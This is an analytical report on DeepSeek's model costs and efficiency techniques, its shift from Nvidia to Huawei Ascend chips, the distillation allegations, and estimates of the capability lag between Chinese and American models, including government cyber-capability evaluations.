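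The $5.6 million is the rental price of one successful run, and it excludes most of what DeepSeek spent to make that run possible. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs, which would include any failed ideas. It also leaves out salaries, data collection and the purchase of the chips, which at $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million before servers and cables. DeepSeek also trained V3 to reason partly on the outputs of another of its models, whose own training isn't included in the 5,000 hours of final tuning. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in all.

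American companies rarely publish the equivalent figure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that month that one of its leading 2024 models had cost "a few" tens of millions of dollars to train. He has an interest in the comparison, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the chip controls. If he is right, V3 was several times cheaper to train than an American counterpart. Some people compared the $5.6 million cost of V3's training run with the billions that American companies spend on data centres, which serve their whole business.

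### R1 and the market shock of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek made it from V3's base model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Many of the problems were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. An early version trained only with reinforcement learning improved its accuracy on a US mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

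The usual form of reinforcement learning needs a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good each answer is. DeepSeek's method does without it by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them with each other:

Advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

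Training R1 cost $294,000, according to the paper DeepSeek published in *Nature* in September 2025. That covers 147,000 H800 hours, again at $2 an hour. Of these, 101,000 were used for the early version, 5,000 for preparing examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. The figure excludes the cost of training V3, on which R1 depends. Training both models cost about $5.9 million, with the same omissions as before.

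DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart, and on 27 January Nvidia's share price fell 17 per cent. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company until then. Investors feared that demand for chips would fall if good models needed so little computing power.

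Others expected more efficient AI to increase demand for chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. The evidence so far strongly favours this view. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the crash, and about three times that in the quarter to October 2026.

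### V4: less work per token, more training

DeepSeek used its savings to train on a larger scale. In April 2026 it released previews of two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Both can handle a context of a million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels.

Long texts take a lot of computation because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, reduces this work with sparse attention. A first pass that takes little computation scores all the earlier tokens for relevance, and the model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 with the highest scores.

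V4 compresses the text before searching it, and it alternates between two kinds of layers:

- In one kind, the model merges every four tokens into a single entry. A text of a million tokens becomes 250,000 entries, and V4-Pro picks out the 1,024 most relevant for a close reading.
- In the other kind, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry. That leaves about 7,800, few enough to read them all.

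In both kinds of layers, the model also uses the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most. This is like working from a rough summary of a whole book, the most relevant passages in shorthand, and the current page in full.

With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation as V3.2 for each new token and 10 per cent as much KV cache. A common older design with V4-Pro's 61 layers would need about 250 gigabytes of cache at that length. DeepSeek puts V4's cache at about 2 per cent of that, or 5 gigabytes. V4-Pro saves little or no computation on a short question, because it uses 49 billion parameters for each token and V3.2 uses only 37 billion.

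DeepSeek's training compute shows how it used these gains. The table estimates that compute at six operations per active parameter per token. The estimate leaves out attention and the final tuning, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
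| V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with about a quarter less compute than V3, yet its base model beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. DeepSeek used three times V3's compute for V4-Pro to get the best model it could. If its chips worked at the same rate as in 2024, training V4-Pro would have taken about 7.9 million H800 hours and cost nearly $16 million at $2 an hour.

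DeepSeek also uses more compute for tuning after the main training. V3's final tuning took 0.2 per cent of its chip-hours. In the V3.2 paper, DeepSeek reported a budget for this stage of more than 10 per cent of the cost of the main training. It also attributed V3.2's narrower knowledge, compared with the leading closed models, to less training compute, and said it would scale up.

V4 also depends less on fast links. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that one gigabyte a second of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations a second, if communication and calculation overlap fully. At the 340 trillion operations a second that DeepSeek's H800s averaged on V3, a chip would need only about 56 gigabytes a second for the traffic between experts, far below the first US rule's threshold of 600. In tests on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, DeepSeek's new software for overlapping the two ran inference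 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without the overlap.

### V4.1 and the price of using it

DeepSeek released its newest design, V4.1-Flash, on 10 September 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). The model has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it has 40 layers, and most prompt tokens skip most of the computation in the last 20.

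This suits AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and read much more than they write. If an agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000, V4.1-Flash would need about a sixth as much arithmetic as V4-Pro, not counting attention.

V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion parameters in a component called Engram. In DeepSeek's earlier research, Engram was a large table in which the model looks up short sequences of words. The table can be stored in a server's ordinary memory instead of in HBM. The KV cache also shrank again, because layers share it and DeepSeek stores it in 4-bit numbers. It needs a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the disk space that the previous generation's cache did. DeepSeek (2026) reports that it has cut the cache by a factor of 437 since its first models.

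Disk space matters because DeepSeek saves the caches of earlier prompts. When an agent sends the same instructions or code again, the system loads the saved cache instead of recalculating it, and DeepSeek charges far less for those tokens. The table gives its prices in dollars per million tokens. The 2025 prices come from an old version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, and the V4 prices are the ones DeepSeek listed before a change in August 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives the latest prices.

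| Model | Input, cached | Input, new | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3 (early 2025) | 0.07 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| R1 (early 2025) | 0.14 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| V4-Flash (before August 2026) | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| V4-Pro (before August 2026) | 0.0036 | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak (September 2026) | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| V4.1-Flash, peak (September 2026) | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

Prices for cached input have fallen steeply since 2025, which reflects the work on the cache. But V4.1-Flash, though a much better model than V3, costs slightly more per output token at peak times than V3 did in early 2025. The September price cut also followed a sharp rise in August, when DeepSeek (2026) introduced peak and off-peak rates. A later version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* shows that the cached price of V4-Flash rose from $0.0028 to $0.007 off-peak and $0.014 at peak. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*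 (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts the September cut in the cached price at 60 per cent.

DeepSeek's paid service probably covered its running costs in early 2025, despite its low prices. In March, the company published figures for one day on which an average of about 1,800 H800s served its V3 and R1 users. Renting those chips would have cost $87,000, and charging R1's full prices for all usage would have brought in $562,000. Actual revenue was much lower because many people used the models free or at a discount.

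The efficiency depends on scale. Mixture-of-experts works best when many users keep all the experts busy, and DeepSeek invites organisations to discuss large deployments if they have 2,000 chips and a storage cluster. A university with one server can download V4.1-Flash but can't run it nearly as cheaply as DeepSeek does.

DeepSeek stopped serving V4-Pro on 14 September, a month after its full release, and has since sent requests for it to V4.1-Flash, saying the smaller model was better, faster and cheaper. An update on 17 October, which DeepSeek (2026) described as stronger and less wordy, also saves compute because shorter answers use fewer tokens. A larger V4.1-Pro is due, but DeepSeek (2026) had not listed it among its releases by late November.

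### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

A popular explanation for this is that the US controls backfired, because a shortage of chips forced DeepSeek to invent better methods. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites him while arguing that even very effective controls on hardware can't completely stop progress in the countries they target.

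In the same interview, Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of this gap to weaker model design and training, and half to learning less from their data. He presented DeepSeek's work as an attempt to close the gap and did not describe scarcity as an advantage.

Many of the methods DeepSeek uses came from companies with plenty of chips. Google researchers developed the modern form of mixture-of-experts from 2017 and proposed sharing keys and values between attention heads in 2019. A team at Meta published the version of multi-token prediction that DeepSeek adapted. Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into its chips, and Microsoft researchers had trained models with it before DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek improved these methods and made them work together at a very large scale, which was a considerable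 feat.

Companies with ample chips have cut their costs just as fast. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of GPT-4's output. Sixteen months later it charged $0.60 for GPT-4o mini, which came close to GPT-4 on common tests. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Every developer has a reason to save compute, because it can then use the same chips to train a better model or serve more customers.

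Chip scarcity probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on more than how inventive it was, though nobody can observe what it would have done with unlimited H100s. DeepSeek took care to work around slow links between chips, which is consistent with its use of the H800, whose links are slower than the H100's. Its long effort to shrink the key-value cache is consistent with China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but American companies also need to save memory when handling long contexts.

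Efficient methods also help companies that have more chips. If a technique cuts the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds, a company with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 30,000, but a company with 100,000 can do what used to take 300,000 and still has ten times the capacity. The leading American developers may even benefit more than DeepSeek on balance, because DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail while they keep most of theirs secret.

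Falling costs let a smaller company reach a given capability sooner, however far ahead a larger company is by then. This matters when a government worries about a particular capability, such as help with designing a weapon. Efficiency therefore weakens controls meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach altogether much more than it weakens controls meant to preserve a lead.

DeepSeek's fundraising suggests that it doesn't expect efficiency to replace hardware. 刘 reports that Tencent put about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) into DeepSeek's first funding round, which closed in June 2026. According to market reports that DeepSeek has not commented on, it was seeking another 50 billion yuan.

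### The distillation allegations

American companies and officials attribute DeepSeek's low costs to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They accuse DeepSeek of distilling competitors' models without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of service. Developers commonly distill their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate V4 specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model.

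OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and David Sacks of the White House called the evidence substantial. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to DeepSeek were still getting around OpenAI's restrictions, partly by routing requests through third parties to hide their origin. Neither OpenAI nor Sacks said how much data was involved.

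Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 (less than 1 per cent of the total) to DeepSeek. Anthropic based these claims on network addresses, account data and information from other companies, which outsiders can't check. It also argued that the finding strengthened the case for chip controls, a policy it already supported.

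In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused organisations, most of them Chinese, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the claim groundless, and its embassy in Washington objected to what it considers unjustified suppression of Chinese companies.

DeepSeek gave its fullest response with the *Nature* paper. It denied deliberately training V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. By 2024, almost any model trained on the web could have learned from OpenAI's models in this way.

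Even if Anthropic's count is right, 150,000 exchanges would be a tiny share of the data in DeepSeek's main training. At a generous 5,000 tokens each, they would total 750 million tokens, about 0.002 per cent of the 33 trillion used to train V4-Pro. They could matter more in the final tuning, where good examples are scarce. R1's tuning used about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 high-quality answers would have been a substantial addition. Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers, which can be more useful than copying its text.

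Distillation can make a model more capable for a given budget, because someone else has paid to train the teacher model. The savings in arithmetic and memory come from the design of DeepSeek's models, not from distillation. Anyone with enough chips can measure these savings by downloading the parameters and running the models.

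## Moving Chinese models off Nvidia's software

A downloaded DeepSeek model consists of a huge set of numbers and a description of the calculations to perform with them. Running those calculations quickly on a chip takes much more software, and most developers have written theirs for CUDA, the platform through which programs use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and nearly two decades of code, tools and university courses are built around it. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN. A developer who switches to CANN has to rewrite the parts of their software that rely on CUDA, tune them for the Ascend chip and check that the model still behaves the same way.

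### The layers between a model and a chip

Programmers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, where a single line can multiply two matrices without mentioning any chip. The framework passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that does the arithmetic on one kind of chip. A compiler turns the kernel into instructions for that chip, and a communication library moves data between chips. When a model moves to a new kind of chip, its own code can stay almost the same, but nearly all the software beneath it has to change.

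| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei | DeepSeek's tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch through an adapter, or MindSpore | None |
| Inference engine | vLLM and others | vLLM and others | DeepInfer |
| Kernels | CUDA libraries | CANN libraries | DeepGEMM, FlashMLA |
| Kernel language | CUDA C++ | Ascend C | TileLang |
| Communication library | NCCL | HCCL | DeepEP |

Kernels need the most tuning, because a good one divides its work to fit the chip. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports measurements of an Ascend 950PR with 28 cores for matrix arithmetic and 56 "vector" cores for other calculations. The test ran many copies of a program in which each memory read supplies the address of the next, so the chip can't fetch ahead. The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies and 182 with 56, but it jumped to 391 with 64, probably because eight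 copies had to wait for a second round. A kernel that splits its work into 64 equal pieces would therefore take about 75 per cent longer than one that splits the same work into 56. Nvidia's H800 has 132 processing units, so a kernel that divides its work to suit the H800 may run poorly on the Ascend.

Shan and Patel also found that the 950PR's cores fall into two groups with different memory delays, matching the chip's two dies. Huawei makes several variants with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because many dies and memory stacks miss the intended specification. Engineers may have to tune for more than one variant.

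Tuning software can matter more than the choice of chip. After DeepSeek released V4, software improvements alone made it run about 100 times as fast on AMD's chips within 26 days, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. The gain was so large mostly because the first version was slow, but a company moving to an unfamiliar chip also starts with untuned software.

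Checking is also tedious, because chips round numbers and order their additions differently, and engineers have to tell harmless differences from mistakes. In *ds4 ascend*, a project to run V4-Flash on Huawei's chips, the developer compared intermediate results with those from an ordinary processor. The program stops if any step lacks an Ascend kernel, because otherwise that step could run unnoticed on the slower ordinary processor. One bug deleted a table from memory while a kernel was still reading it. The developer has postponed optimizing for speed.

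### How DeepSeek and Huawei divide the work

Huawei supplies the chips, its CANN software and the basic communication library, while DeepSeek supplies leading models, engineers who can write fast kernels, and heavy traffic for testing. Shan and Patel call this a trade, since Huawei has no frontier developer of its own to show that its chips work and DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

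The investor Kai-Fu Lee recalled that Nvidia's Jensen Huang once visited DeepSeek's engineers to discuss a bottleneck in moving data, and that they suggested changes to the chip design, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026). Huawei can now get the same kind of advice from DeepSeek.

DeepSeek tested V4 on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips and still maintains software for both, which suggests that it wants to be able to use either. This seems to count against the stronger claim in China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* that DeepSeek built V4 for Huawei's chip instead of adapting it afterwards.

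TileLang, a language from Peking University for writing kernels, makes it easier to move models off Nvidia's software. The programmer describes a calculation in tiles, which are blocks of numbers small enough for the chip's fastest memory, and a compiler for each chip works out how to assign tiles to cores and when to transfer data. One kernel can in principle run on several makes of chip, but the best settings differ, and DeepSeek still keeps separate Ascend versions of some libraries.

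On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and five other tools. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, FlashMLA handles attention, and DeepEP carries tokens between experts on different chips. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, reports that a November update brought FlashMLA to 98.5 per cent of the Ascend 950's available arithmetic speed when reading prompts and 86.1 per cent when writing answers. The published speeds are 425 and 372 trillion operations a second, so both percentages imply a peak of about 432 trillion.

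Better software can therefore do little to speed up this kernel on this chip. Nvidia's B200 has about five times the Ascend's peak speed at 16-bit arithmetic, but it runs DeepSeek's attention kernels only about three times as fast. Careful programming has made up for some of the hardware gap.

### Inference: in production

DeepInfer is the software DeepSeek uses to serve its models to the public. It schedules users' requests, calls the kernels and reuses saved work. It processes prompts on ordinary eight-chip machines and generates answers on groups of 64 to 128 linked chips, because the two jobs strain the hardware differently (卜, *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*). DeepSeek first released the code on 20 October 2026. On 1 December it added the production code for Ascend, along with figures from two hours of live service on the 950DT.

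DeepSeek compared the Ascend with an unnamed rival. The table gives the figures reported in HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026).

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New input read, tokens a second per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 |
| Output written, tokens a second per chip | 7,409 | 17,840 |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
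| Revenue per chip-hour at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan ($17.60) | 318.1 yuan |

The short wait depends on DeepSeek's caches. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, but 97.2 per cent of those tokens were already in a cache, so the chips had to process an average of fewer than 3,000 new tokens per prompt. A service whose users sent mostly new text would be much slower.

The revenue figure is plausible. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices and the 80 per cent load that 赵 reports, a chip processing prompts would bring in about $19 an hour and one generating answers about $13. These figures leave out costs, and an Ascend would match its rival only if buying and running it cost no more than 37 per cent as much. Electricity may not be the main obstacle, because Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's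 GB300.

Zhao suspects that the rival chip is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, since DeepInfer supports that generation. If DeepSeek measured it on its own service, the company has used chips that Washington doesn't license for export to China, perhaps by renting them abroad.

Chinese commentators see the release as a turning point. Liu Dingding, an analyst quoted in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), argues that small companies no longer have to start from scratch. He is partly right, but the code supports only V4.1-Flash, and DeepSeek has not released all the components that manage caches and balance traffic across many machines, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). Other models will need their own tuning.

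Cunningham notes that Chinese chips also differ from one another in their software and number formats, so developers can't simply combine Ascends with chips from Cambricon, Moore Threads or other Chinese companies in one training cluster. AI Proem's *Part 2* cautions that running V4 on Ascend did not show that CANN had matched CUDA. The December figures are much stronger evidence that CANN has matched CUDA for inference, but CUDA also supports many other kinds of work, from new research ideas to scientific simulation.

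### Post-training: one reported run

Post-training refines a finished base model, and much of it resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, chips spend most of their time generating answers, which are scored automatically. The chips must then update the model's parameters, a step that Chinese chips have had trouble with.

The run on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs in mid-2026 included that step. According to Feng, the team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, the planned change and a record of past changes. That comes to 26 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 200 of these chips before any text is processed.

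The Shenzhen government's post about the run gave no speed or comparison with Nvidia. Huawei's named partners were three research institutions in Shenzhen, and DeepSeek was not among them. The run is good evidence that full post-training is possible on Ascend, but it does little to show that DeepSeek does it routinely. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could plausibly handle its inference and much of its post-training.

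### Pre-training: Meituan's model and the plan for V5

Pre-training, which builds the base model, is the hardest job to move. The chips work in step for weeks, so one slow chip delays all the others, and an undetected arithmetic error can spoil the model. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but never completed a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) also blamed Huawei's chips for a delay in DeepSeek's next model.

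DeepSeek may have used Ascends for part of V4's training, as Reuters reported, but Cunningham finds that the evidence does not establish that it used them for pre-training. Shen (2026) states in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* that V4-Pro relied on Chinese chips only for inference.

The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training is LongCat-2.0, a model that the food delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion for each token. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* describes training on more than 35 trillion tokens without having to return to an earlier saved version. The training took 1.0 × 10^25 operations by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, which is about as many as V4-Pro took.

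Meituan had to deal with broken hardware, failed communication between chips, memory shortages and unstable arithmetic. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that Meituan's engineers cut the daily failure rate by over 70 per cent and rewrote kernels so that repeated calculations gave bit-for-bit identical results. The 50,000-chip cluster eventually processed over a trillion tokens a day.

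At a trillion tokens a day, each of Meituan's chips averaged about 67 trillion operations a second, a fifth of what DeepSeek got from each H800 when it trained V3. Fifty thousand of them therefore did the work of about 10,000 H800s. Using five times as many chips is expensive, but a rich company can afford it, and the main training would have taken only about five weeks.

Meituan has not named the chip, but Cunningham suspects it was the Ascend 910B or something similar, because Meituan used Huawei's communication library and disclosed that each chip had less memory than an H800. If he is right, the chips may not be entirely domestic, since Huawei built many chips of that generation with dies from TSMC. LongCat performs competently in outside tests but below the leading models. Its data or design could explain that gap as easily as its chips.

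DeepSeek may be the next to try training on Huawei's Ascend chips. In November 2026 the Chinese newspaper *STAR Market Daily*, citing industry sources, reported that DeepSeek planned to train its V5 model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) adds that the Ascend 950 would be the main training chip. DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan by early December.

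Huawei's chips may be fast enough to train a large model. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s might take five. At the speed implied by his central estimate, 16,000 950DTs could repeat V4-Pro's main training in about two months if they did nothing else. But the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a new model needs, since developers first train many smaller versions to test ideas. DeepSeek would need far more Huawei chips, or would have to keep running its experiments on Nvidia's.

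DeepSeek may be planning a cluster on the scale of a gigawatt, according to Gerke in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. If each chip drew as much power as a 910C, the cluster would need about 670,000 chips, most of what Huawei hoped to make in 2026. A frontier model trained on Huawei chips would complicate any agreement that relied on tracking Nvidia's chips.

### What would count as self-sufficiency?

Beijing's plans cover software as well as chips. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan list basic software and integrated circuits among the technologies that need exceptional state effort. The government's "AI Plus" programme, launched in August 2025, mainly promotes the use of AI across the economy, but it also calls for work on AI chips and the software around them. Using AI in factories, offices and public services mostly requires inference, so the programme can advance on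 Ascend chips even if pre-training stays on Nvidia's. The Shenzhen government similarly said in its post that the V4-Pro run would "help enhance the self-reliance of China's AI industry chain".

Algorithmic self-sufficiency is the ability to build and run competitive models with methods and software that don't depend on foreign suppliers. If that means keeping today's models running after a complete cut-off, DeepSeek is probably close. Much of the software that DeepSeek and Huawei use began in the United States, including PyTorch at Meta, vLLM at the University of California, Berkeley, and TVM, the compiler that TileLang is built on, at the University of Washington. But all three are open source, so Chinese companies can keep the copies they already have.

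Staying competitive is harder. DeepSeek has drawn heavily on foreign research, and a developer cut off from new work abroad would have to come up with comparable ideas at home. Chinese researchers clearly can produce good ideas, and American companies use them too, so some dependence on foreign research is normal in science. It becomes a weakness only if the best foreign methods stay secret, as more of them now do.

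The most demanding test would be to develop a leading model entirely on Chinese chips, from the first small experiments to serving users every day. LongCat comes closest, but it is not a leading model, and V5 would be a better test. Even if V5 succeeded, the hardware would still depend on foreign chipmaking equipment. DeepInfer's Ascend version also needs host processors that use the instruction set of Arm, a British company. Liang reportedly puts Huawei about two years behind Nvidia.

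## How far behind Chinese models are, and how much the controls explain

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models two to ten months behind the best American ones. Most researchers measure the lag by taking a Chinese model's score on a set of tests, finding the first American model that scored as high, and counting the time between the two releases. Their estimates vary mainly because they use different tests.

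Many of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. This is a fair stand-in because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models and often release the weights of their best models. In a table Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

### The US government's estimate

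The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) ran the model on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It combined the results with a method from exam marking that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, so that examiners can compare students who sat different papers:

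Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally. It reports capability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time. The American model closest to V4-Pro was GPT-5, from August 2025.

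Three of the nine benchmarks produce most of the gap. On the other six, V4-Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. But it solved only 32 per cent of the hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. It also scored 44 to GPT-5.5's 78 on rewriting programs in another language, and 46 to 79 on abstract puzzles. The questions in the programming and puzzle tests are not public, so developers can't easily train on them.

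That is a good reason to trust those two tests, but it also means that outsiders can't check them. Commenters on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* noticed that CAISI's scores for two American models on the puzzles were about six points below the official results. CAISI explains that it averages the puzzle scores differently. It scored V4-Pro the same way, so the difference probably has little effect on the ranking.

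A more serious objection is that CAISI let each model use the same number of tokens per task, although V4-Pro's tokens are far cheaper. According to British government figures, a long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. A test with equal spending would probably show a smaller gap, at least on tasks where it is obvious which attempt worked.

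Some readers also distrust CAISI because it belongs to the department that writes the chip controls. CAISI addressed some of this suspicion by committing to its benchmarks before seeing the results, running V4-Pro on its own rented servers, and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It also published cost results that favored DeepSeek, with V4-Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had reported that DeepSeek was behind on cost as well as performance. At the prices DeepSeek listed before August 2026, which were a quarter of those CAISI used, V4-Pro would have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks.

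Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag of six months. It matched GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Part of that improvement may come from a change in the tests. The published results no longer include the abstract puzzles, which were among V4-Pro's weakest areas, and GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro score nearly the same on most of the benchmarks they share.

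### Shorter estimates

In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek itself claimed a lag of three to six months on standard reasoning tests. In its internal tests of longer tasks, V4-Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, using an index that merges many benchmarks. It had put the average at three months in October 2025. The difference is too small to show a trend, because the index is imprecise for any single model. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range it would have been more than eight months behind, and at the top it would have matched the best model then on the market.

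*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), makes the most recent comparison. It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot released its model's parameters on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because time had passed. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and measuring the lag to that date gives 52 days.

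The same model does better or worse on other rankings. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro came second on a different Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Fable 5.1. But it came 13th on Agent Arena, which scores models by how users react during real work, though it was still the best open-weight model there. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that this ranking drew on more than 17,500 sessions.

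### Cybersecurity

Governments have measured hacking ability most closely, because a lag gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on 70 short tasks, but on simulated attacks against whole networks it got only as far as a Claude model nearly seven months old. Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

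Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out that month, and analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, described the gap as a matter of weeks. Three days later the British and American institutes published early results that suggested a larger gap. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of them. The institutes tested K3 on only a few benchmarks.

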